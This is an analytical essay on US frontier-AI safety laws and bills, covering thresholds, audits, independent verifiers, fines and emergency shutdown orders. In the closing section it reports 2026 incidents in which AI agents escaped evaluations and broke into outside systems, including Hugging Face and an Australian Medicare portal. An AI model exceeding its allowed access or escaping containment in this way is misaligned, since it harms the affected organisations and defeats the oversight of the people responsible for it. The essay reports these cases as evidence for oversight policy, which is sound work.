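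A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay to write and follow a framework. Even if that cost Cedar $5 million a year, it would be a quarter of one percent of what the company spent last year. The usual argument for a revenue test, that startups cannot afford paperwork meant for large companies, is therefore a poor reason to exempt Cedar, though it is a good reason to exempt a small company adapting someone else's model.

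The federal revenue test seems to add little once a company has spent $1 billion on AI. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, so almost any such company with a product on sale would meet the test. It mainly exempts laboratories that haven't launched a product.

A developer could also use a model for more than a year before it had to publish a framework. Suppose Birch had opened on January 1, 2027, with the same steady spending and revenue, and the FRONTIER Act had become law that year. Birch would meet the revenue test after 20 months and reach $1 billion in spending after 24 months. Under the bill, a developer's status depends on its totals on the first day of each month, so Birch would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and have 90 days to publish its framework. If it had trained its model at the end of its first year, it would have used that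 model for about 15 months before federal law required a framework.

The Illinois test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that grows quickly can wait longer before it counts as large. A developer that earned its first $500 million between January and June 2028 would not count as large until January 1, 2029. It would then apparently have no time to prepare its framework, because the act gives a newly large developer 90 days to arrange its audit but no similar period for the framework.

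### Efficient and distilled models

Delta, by contrast, has customers and revenue, but its model falls below the American computing threshold. Governor Newsom raised this kind of problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as much. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so it is weak evidence about the exact rate in 2026, but even a much slower rate would eventually make a fixed threshold a poor guide to a model's capability.

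In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which did about as well as leading closed models in the company's own tests, had cost around $5.6 million in chip time. The size of the model and its training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. That figure of $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend, but the law counts the operations in the training run.

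Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller model can keep much of the larger one's skill. The American definitions count the computation used in the original training run and in later work on the model itself, but they don't mention the computation that went into a separate model whose answers served as training data. If Acme distilled its 10^27-operation model into one that took 10^24 operations, the smaller model would probably not be a frontier model. The Illinois and federal framework duties apply only to a developer's frontier models, so Acme, though a large developer, could leave the smaller model out of its framework and release it without a transparency report.

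A threshold at 10^26 covers the companies most likely to reach a dangerous ability first but misses many of those that reach it later. Defenders of a computing threshold can point out that the biggest companies use efficient methods too, and apply them to far more computation. A new danger will therefore probably appear first in a model above the threshold, whose developer has to look for it. Researchers would then learn from Acme's published work that models of a certain ability can break into company networks. But two years later, Delta might build a model with the same ability and would not have to publish anything.

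### Later training and unpublished totals

Developers now do much of their training after the first run. The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act account for this by adding the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, to those used in the first run. If Delta had trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would cross the threshold.

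Computation that a model uses while answering questions does not count as training. If two companies ran the same model, and one let it work on a problem for a minute while the other let it work for a week, the second might get far more dangerous results, but the law would count the same amount of computation for both.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so it cannot avoid the law by leaving the training unfinished. There is some doubt about when a run starts to count, because the same laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could argue halfway through a run that no such model existed yet. The sensible reading is that a run counts from the start if the developer plans to exceed the threshold, but officials would then need to know the plan.

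Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a developer is above the computation threshold. Companies frequently keep their training totals secret, so outsiders have to estimate them, as Epoch AI did for xAI's Grok 4. The disclosure statements in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act cover contacts, offices and owners, but not computation. The federal register would list the companies that had filed, so a company that had wrongly or dishonestly placed itself below the threshold would be missing from it. Revenue is easier to check at a company with public accounts, and much harder at a private one like Cedar.

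A cost test has the same problem, and it also requires a choice of whose prices to use. The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill on shutting down AI systems, uses American cloud prices. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers a system whose training would cost more than $100 million at those prices and which earned its operator at least $500 million in the prior year. A company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs. Cedar would still not be covered, because its system earns almost nothing.

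### Affiliates, open weights and foreign companies

A company could try to stay below the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a separate subsidiary. Illinois prevents this by also counting the revenue of any company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its owner. If a bank with $50 billion in revenue owned Cedar, Cedar would need a framework in Illinois.

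The FRONTIER Act is meant to do the same, but its definition seems to contain a mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or has a similar indirect relationship to it. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The bank's revenue would count if it owned Cedar through a holding company but not if it held the shares itself. A court might well reject such a strange result, but Congress could prevent the argument by adding the words "directly or indirectly" from Illinois's definition.

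Neither definition counts an investor that doesn't control the developer. A large technology company could own 20 percent of Cedar, supply its chips and sell its models, and Cedar would still count as having $1 million in revenue.

Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get no exemption. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a change that could require a new transparency report. Revenue is an especially poor measure of these developers' reach. If Cedar gave its model away, millions of people might use it and other companies might earn billions from it, while Cedar's own revenue stayed near zero. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also remove the safeguards, which makes it more useful to have Cedar's assessment before the release.

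Foreign companies can also meet the American definitions. The federal bill applies to entities in interstate or foreign commerce, and neither it nor the Illinois act limits the revenue test to American sales. A Chinese company with a frontier model and large sales at home could therefore have to publish a framework under the Illinois act. A foreign developer that used as little computing power as DeepSeek did in 2024 would not meet the computing test, no matter how many Americans used its model.

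### Who can change the thresholds?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published.

This fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, which tell the official to set each threshold where it would best cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, since they let a smaller run produce a dangerous model. If the Under Secretary found that models at 2 × 10^25 operations, the size of Delta's, could help someone make a biological weapon, the official could publish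 that finding but would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

Using the FRONTIER Act's power to increase thresholds can only release companies that the law already covers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) nonetheless describes this power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

One good reason to limit the power in this way is that companies would know no official could extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, expressed a similar fear in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which he said draws the line at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That seems exaggerated if the draft keeps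 the money tests from Anthropic's June framework, since few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. Money tests also weaken the case for a one-way power over the computing threshold. If an official lowered the threshold to 10^25 under the FRONTIER Act, small companies might have to submit reports, but the money tests would still exempt them from publishing a framework.

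The EU has more freedom to act because, as CSIS notes, it can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can consider a model's abilities and number of users, among other things, and a developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. This approach deals with Delta much better than a fixed threshold does, but a developer below the threshold cannot be sure that it will stay exempt.

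Illinois sets its thresholds in the act itself. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency can use its yearly report to recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them. That may be easier in Illinois than in Congress, given how quickly the state passed SB 315.

Trahan's November revision does not appear to change the federal thresholds or the one-way power. Lau and colleagues list changes from Politico's report, and none of them concerns either provision. Trahan could still rewrite the coverage rules before she introduces a new version.

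## Who would check that developers follow their frameworks?

A compliance audit tests whether Acme followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework is good enough. Suppose Acme has set its threshold at nineteen captured networks out of twenty, and its new model captures fifteen. Acme runs the test as promised, records the result and, because it is below the threshold, releases the model without extra safeguards. Acme would pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment based on the same records, because a model that can take over fifteen company networks is already dangerous.

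Illinois requires only the compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would require both, but the adequacy assessment would apply only to the very largest developers.

A compliance audit is still worth having. Without one, if Acme had set its threshold at two networks and released a model that had captured five, the public would depend on Acme or one of its employees to reveal it.

### The Illinois audit step by step

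Illinois doesn't license auditors, so a developer can choose any firm that meets the conditions in the Illinois General Assembly's text. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Someone with no relevant experience would probably no longer qualify, but an accounting firm that had brought in a few safety researchers for an earlier job might.

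Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Acme can pay Elm, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on what Elm finds. The act does not define "financial interest". Elm clearly couldn't own shares in Acme, but it is less clear whether a separate $10 million consulting contract would disqualify it. The rule covers only the two companies. If one of Elm's staff has a conflict of interest, the report has to disclose it, but the act does not require Elm to remove that person from the audit.

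Acme must give Elm all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything Acme publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, Acme may require Elm to read them on Acme's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Because the act mentions only materials, Elm has no clear right to interview engineers or rerun a test on the model.

Elm then checks whether Acme complies with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The act limits the audit to that section, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act. The deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so Elm would not have to check whether Acme complies with them.

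Elm's report has to contain:

- whether Acme has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and advice on complying better
- a detailed assessment of Acme's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest, and how Elm manages them
- the methods and the kinds of information Elm used
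- the lead auditor's signature

Elm doesn't have to give an opinion on whether nineteen networks is a sensible threshold.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Acme must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Officials can ask for access to the report, but this clause gives them only a redacted version, a strange limit given that they have to decide whether Acme broke the law. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

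The act requires audits from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the first ones. The framework duty begins the same day, so an auditor who started then would find no record of a developer following a framework under Illinois law. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then, which would also give auditors practice.

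### Michigan's clause and the audits that disappeared

Michigan's HB 4668 would also require a yearly outside audit of whether a developer had followed its own protocol, and the auditor would have to point out any places where the protocol is too unclear to tell. This is a useful addition, because a company can make a promise so vague that nobody could show the company broke it. Michigan's audit requirement would cover more companies than Illinois's. Birch and Cedar, the invented laboratories with large budgets and little revenue, would need auditors in Michigan but not in Illinois.

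In July 2025, California's SB 53 also would have required a yearly independent audit starting in 2030, but Senator Wiener's amendments removed it in September, shortly before the final votes. New York's audit requirement was dropped during the legislature's negotiations with Governor Hochul.

California's audit requirement did not survive, even though it would have started in 2030, two years later than the one in Illinois. Support from leading developers and Senate Republicans is therefore a better explanation for why the Illinois audit survived than the postponement to 2028.

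### From one federal check to two

The June draft of the Great American AI Act assigned all the checking of developers' compliance, including audits every six months, to private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The relevant section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is titled "Independent verification organization audits and assessments". The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have licensed and overseen the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

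The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require every large developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework, starting on the date the framework itself was due. Much of this clause matches the Illinois act almost word for word, but the developer would have to give the auditor access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The auditor could then question, for example, the engineer who ran a developer's network test. The auditor would not need a license.

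Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to continually assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The assessment would cover the models they use internally as well as those they release.

| Check | Question | Who chooses the checker | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Did the developer comply with section 10, including its own framework? | The developer | Yearly |
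| Michigan audit (bill) | Did the developer follow its protocol? | The developer | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Did the developer follow its framework? | The developer | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act assessment (bill) | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

### How a licensed verifier would work

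To get a license, an IVO would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would keep the license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

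Suppose Acme received an assessment report on June 1. The IVO would send the report to the Under Secretary at the same time, so Acme could not hold it back or negotiate changes first. Acme would have until June 15 to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. If Acme replied on June 15, the IVO would have until June 22 to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough. By July 1, Acme would have to send the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

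If the IVO learned after submitting a report that the model had a new ability that made its findings wrong, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

The IVO would judge Acme against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. This standard is very hard to apply.

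Suppose Acme's model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible attack with it would do $2 trillion in damage. If the chance of that attack is 0.5 percent, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 2 percent, it is $40 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably estimate such a chance to within a factor of four, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

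The standard also allows a more profitable or useful model to be more dangerous. If the expected benefits were $200 billion, Acme's model would pass even with a 9 percent chance of the same $2 trillion attack, because the expected damage would be $180 billion. The bill lets an IVO propose its own methods, so it would not have to use this calculation, but it would still have to weigh benefits against catastrophe to follow the definition. Many people would not accept a 9 percent chance of such a disaster in return for any product.

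### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The Illinois act stops Acme from paying Elm more for a favorable report, but it doesn't stop Acme from replacing Elm the following year. An auditor that wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to be lenient. American law is stricter about audits of public companies' accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars a company's auditor from also selling it certain other services and requires the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years, but the Illinois act has neither rule.

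The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had a second team recheck some of the readings and later paid bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less afterwards.

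The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much effect assigning auditors had on its own. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to recheck than a judgment about a company's safety culture. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings when the company they are checking hires them, and that changing this arrangement can largely fix the problem.

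Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators to companies. Without bill text, it is unclear who would pay the evaluators or whether anyone would recheck their work. An administration could also assign a harsh evaluator to a company it disliked and a lenient one to an ally. Random assignment from a list of licensed bodies, as in Gujarat, would prevent most of that.

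The July text deals with independence mainly through licensing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources. Anthropic's draft federal bill has evaluators register with the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts, and requires them to review developers regularly. Registering might involve much less scrutiny than getting a license.

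The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits. If Acme's model caused a disaster after an IVO had assessed it, victims could sue the IVO only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, probably nobody would take on the work, because one mistake could lead to billions of dollars in claims. But the bill protects IVOs more than it needs to. An IVO that was merely careless would mostly risk losing its license, whereas a cap on damages would have kept some financial penalty.

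### Are there enough qualified auditors?

There is no official count of the organizations that could do this work. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. The sponsors evidently thought a shortage was possible.

Developers' published reports on their models mention a small group of outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. These organizations specialize in testing what a model can do. A compliance audit also requires checking a company's records to see who approved what, which is ordinary work for an accounting firm. Few organizations have much experience with both kinds of work. The Illinois act allows a firm to hire outside experts, and the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment while remaining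 responsible for all of it, so partnerships seem the most likely answer.

The demand for assessors and auditors would be small, at least at first. If the FRONTIER Act's top tier holds about five companies, each producing two assessment reports a year, there would be ten reports a year, plus compliance audits of those five companies and the other large developers. A shortage of people is therefore a reason to phase in the duty, but a weak reason to abandon it.

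A small pool makes independence harder. Many of the people who understand frontier models well have worked, or hope to work, at one of the few companies that build them. If only three IVOs had licenses and five companies needed them, it could be difficult to assign each company an IVO with no connection to it.

Under the federal bill, a very large developer would have one year to retain an IVO, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and the first such license came a year later, Acme would have until March 1, 2029, to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that September. Developers would therefore not have to retain an IVO before one was available. But the duty to have an adequacy assessment would never begin if no IVO got a license, so an administration that opposed the assessments could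 prevent them by licensing none.

California may add to the supply of auditors. Its SB 813 and AB 1405, both from 2026, deal with verification organizations and AI auditors. If they produce a group of organizations that a state has examined, developers could start there when looking for an Illinois auditor.

### What would auditors measure against?

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial statements but not for frontier AI safety, so TechNet's complaint that auditors would have to make subjective judgments has some basis.

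It applies less to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, because a compliance audit tests the developer against its own framework. If Acme promises to withhold a model that captures more than two networks out of twenty, an auditor can count the networks. But if Acme promises to apply "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. Compliance audits may therefore encourage companies to make vague or modest promises, which are easier to keep. The Michigan bill's requirement to report unclear passages would help with vagueness, but only an adequacy assessment would catch a clear promise that was too weak.

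Researchers have begun to propose standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, suggests four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit limited in time, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would help readers judge how far to rely on an audit report. An Illinois auditor who visits once a year, reads what the company provides and may not take notes would surely rank nearer the bottom than the top.

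Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sees the lack of one fixed method as an advantage. It argues that the FRONTIER Act sets a single public goal and lets competing IVOs improve their methods, while the government removes those whose work fails. Competition could produce better tests, but as long as developers choose their own IVO, the one that is easiest to satisfy may win the most clients. Fathom's argument would be much stronger if the government assigned IVOs to developers, because IVOs would then have to compete for the government's confidence.

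AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also backed the July text. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and asked for further improvements, according to Trahan's announcement on Capitol Releases. Praise from organizations devoted to verification is only weak evidence that the system would work, though they understand the practical difficulties better than most.

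### Secrecy and false reassurance

An auditor with full access would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and each additional person who sees them is another potential target for spies. In a 2025 paper on third-party compliance reviews, Aidan Homewood and colleagues list information security risks among the main drawbacks, along with cost and damage to a company's reputation. They argue that practices from other industries can partly address all three.

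Requiring auditors to read documents on the premises is a sensible restriction. A ban on taking notes is harder to defend, because an auditor without notes can't easily support a finding that the company disputes. The FRONTIER Act handles access restrictions better for IVOs than for compliance auditors. A developer's restrictions on an IVO would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

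A company could also keep the public from learning why its auditor was unhappy by blacking out that passage and claiming that it was protecting cybersecurity. In Illinois, no official has a clear power to reject such a redaction in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary or an attorney general could have a redaction in an IVO's report reviewed within 30 days, and could see the full report on request. For compliance audits, the bill's audit clause would give officials only a redacted copy, but its general rule on redactions would give the Under Secretary the full text. Congress should make the two clauses agree.

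Even an honest audit could mislead people who see only the headline. In Illinois, Acme could truthfully announce that independent auditors had found it in substantial compliance with the state's AI safety law, even with its threshold at nineteen networks. The same would apply to Birch under the FRONTIER Act, since it would have a compliance audit but is too small for the top tier and so would have no adequacy assessment.

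Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how much damage misplaced trust can do. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and investors bought the securities because of the ratings. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

The comparison is a good argument against letting developers choose their assessors, but not against audits in general. Without an audit, people would have only the company's word, which can be just as falsely reassuring. Lawmakers could easily reduce this danger by requiring every published summary to state whether the auditor judged the framework's adequacy or only the company's compliance with it.

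## What could governments do when a framework is broken or inadequate?

An auditor can report that Acme broke its framework but cannot make the company fix the breach. If Acme promised to hold back any model that captured more than two networks and then released one that had captured five, a government could fine it or ask a court to make it keep the promise. If Acme instead set its threshold at nineteen networks and released a model that had captured fifteen, it would have broken no promise, and officials would need the power to reject the framework or stop the model.

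The American state laws deal only with a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Several federal proposals would also let officials stop a model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Fines for a broken framework

The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, depending on severity. Latham & Watkins give the same maximums for New York, and $1 million for California. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so a hospital that Acme's model attacked could sue Acme only under other laws, such as negligence law.

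The FRONTIER Act, the bill from Obernolte and Trahan now before the U.S. Congress, also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but it counts each day as a separate violation. If Acme left its model on sale for 30 days in breach of its framework, it could owe $30 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of Acme's $20 billion annual revenue | Share of $600 million annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
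| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 0.17% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | 0.15% | 5% |
| FRONTIER Act, one year | $365 million | 1.8% | 61% |

Acme takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so the first Illinois fine would cost it less than half an hour's revenue. Even the 30-day federal fine might be worth paying, because Acme would take in about $33 million extra if releasing the model a month early raised that month's sales by 2 percent. Birch, which takes in $30 million a year, would lose a whole year's revenue for the same violation. The Illinois and federal fines are both far larger than South Korea's, which reach at most about $20,000.

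The injunction is the more serious threat to a company of Acme's size. Under the federal bill, a court could order Acme to comply with its framework, which here would mean withdrawing the model until the promised safeguard was ready. If all of Acme's revenue came from that model, the company would lose about $55 million a day.

Acme could apparently end the violation, however, by publishing a new framework on day 31 with a threshold of nineteen networks. It would still owe the fine for the first 30 days. The minimum requirements that a federal official would set for frameworks could rule out such a change, but only if they were specific enough.

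### Who could take a developer to court?

The US attorney general could sue under the FRONTIER Act, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' incident reports. Those state attorneys general could still enforce the law if a federal administration didn't want to.

Once the US attorney general sues Acme over a violation, no state can start its own case about it, and any state case already under way must wait. The *Washington Examiner*'s "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" describes a similar rule in the June draft.

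Under the July text, the state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without deciding the merits. But if the US attorney general settled with Acme for $100,000 and a judge approved the deal as a binding resolution, the state probably could not resume its case. A better rule would let the state continue unless the federal government was pursuing its own case seriously, though judges would have to decide what "seriously" means.

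The bill gives private citizens no right to sue a developer for breaking its framework. Such lawsuits would make the law harder to ignore, because victims could sue even when enforcement wasn't a political priority. They could also encourage companies to promise less, since each specific promise could lead to a lawsuit.

### When the framework itself is too weak

Only the very largest developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would decide this by assessing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

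The probabilities are mostly guesswork, but the test would be flawed even if everyone knew them. Suppose Acme's model has expected benefits of $20 billion and expected damage of $10 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that damage. Acme could pass the test without buying the safeguard, because the expected benefits already exceed the expected damage. Under an ordinary rule of reasonable care, the question would be whether Acme had skipped a cheap precaution, which is a better question and often easier to answer.

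The test also adds together benefits and harms that fall on different people. Acme and its customers would receive most of the $20 billion, while the people hurt in an attack might never have used the product.

Failing the test has few direct consequences. Suppose the IVO tells Acme to lower its threshold from nineteen networks to two, and Acme replies on time that it will go only to fifteen. The IVO signs an opinion calling this inadequate, Acme sends that opinion to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the public can read a redacted version of the assessment. Acme would face fines under the bill for refusing access, missing a deadline or lying in its reply, but the bill does not expressly require it to make the recommended correction.

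The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations that cover when corrective action is mandatory. This requirement appears among the rules on licensing IVOs, so it may concern only corrections by the IVO. Breaking those regulations is not on the list of violations that lead to fines.

Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders. This is a good idea, because the government otherwise has few options between a critical report and a complete halt. Without bill text, it is unclear what would justify an order or what would happen to a company that ignored one.

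### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers training, internal use and release, and applies to every frontier developer. Cedar, the well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, would not need a framework under the bill, but the Secretary could still suspend its model. An order could also be narrow, for example by ending public access while letting vetted security firms keep theirs.

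The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Read literally, this means a chance that exists today would be enough, even if the harm might be years away. But the word "imminent" suggests that the harm itself must be close, and a court might well require more than a present chance. Congress should clarify which meaning it intends.

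The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Acme would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary found in writing that there was no time. If Acme received the order on March 1, the process could run like this:

- By March 11, Acme could ask the Commerce Department for an expedited hearing.
- If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by April 10. The department would have to show Acme the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order.
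- On April 15, after 45 days, the provisional order would lapse unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one.
- A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

The order would have to state what would end it and, where a fix was possible, what Acme should do. Acme could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its answers, so Acme could not use either to avoid it. This closes part of the gap that distillation opens in the bill's definitions.

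Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Acme could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, not because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. Acme ordinarily could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it.

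### Other proposals to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast, the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

The outline of the SAFE AI Act is much less specific. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not say who would hold that authority.

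Senate negotiators have discussed going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

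A duty of care would let officials challenge Acme's threshold of nineteen networks directly, by arguing that no careful developer would choose it. But the reports are based on accounts from unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had published no text and were still debating how much power the government should have. Control of the Senate also changes in January.

A government can also examine every model before allowing its release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally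 have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

### What the 2026 incidents add to the case

Supporters of these powers point to the summer of 2026, when developers' own agents entered other organizations' systems. Jacobs complained that AI companies were still regulating themselves even as their models escaped tests and broke into other firms' systems. The best-known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal in June.

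These cases are good evidence that a company can have safety staff, written procedures and a strong wish to avoid embarrassment, and still lose control of an agent. They also show that a power covering only releases is too narrow. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so neither the Senate draft's power to block releases nor the NSA review would clearly have prevented it. The FRONTIER Act's orders would at least cover internal use.

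The disclosed incidents are weaker evidence for shutdown powers. Baker Botts note that none of them caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so it is uncertain that any would have justified an emergency order. The Secretary could have argued that a model able to break into one outside company might do far more damage to another. But an order comes after someone has told the government about the problem, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took weeks to tell anyone. Faster reporting and better containment of agents would have helped more, and a fine for breaking a promise to contain them would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it.

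A stronger argument for a statute is that the government already intervenes. An account on Rep. Ted Lieu's website mentions White House clampdowns on advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down a dangerous system. Without a statute, a company has no fixed deadline for an answer and can't be sure what it must do to resume.

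The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction is valuable, though an official could try to avoid it by citing a lesser danger.

### Error, delay and political misuse

A mistaken 45-day suspension would cost Acme about $2.5 billion if all its revenue came from one model, and hospitals or banks that used the model to find flaws in their own networks would lose access to it. Officials are likely to have poor evidence in the same cases where they feel they have to hurry. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment.

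Opponents of regulation tend to overstate how much delay matters. Waiting sixty days could hurt a developer whose rival is about to launch, but a review that applied to all the leading developers would delay the rival too. The Gottheimer bill also permits release if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency couldn't block a model by doing nothing. However, that rule could allow the release of a dangerous model because the reviewers were slow.

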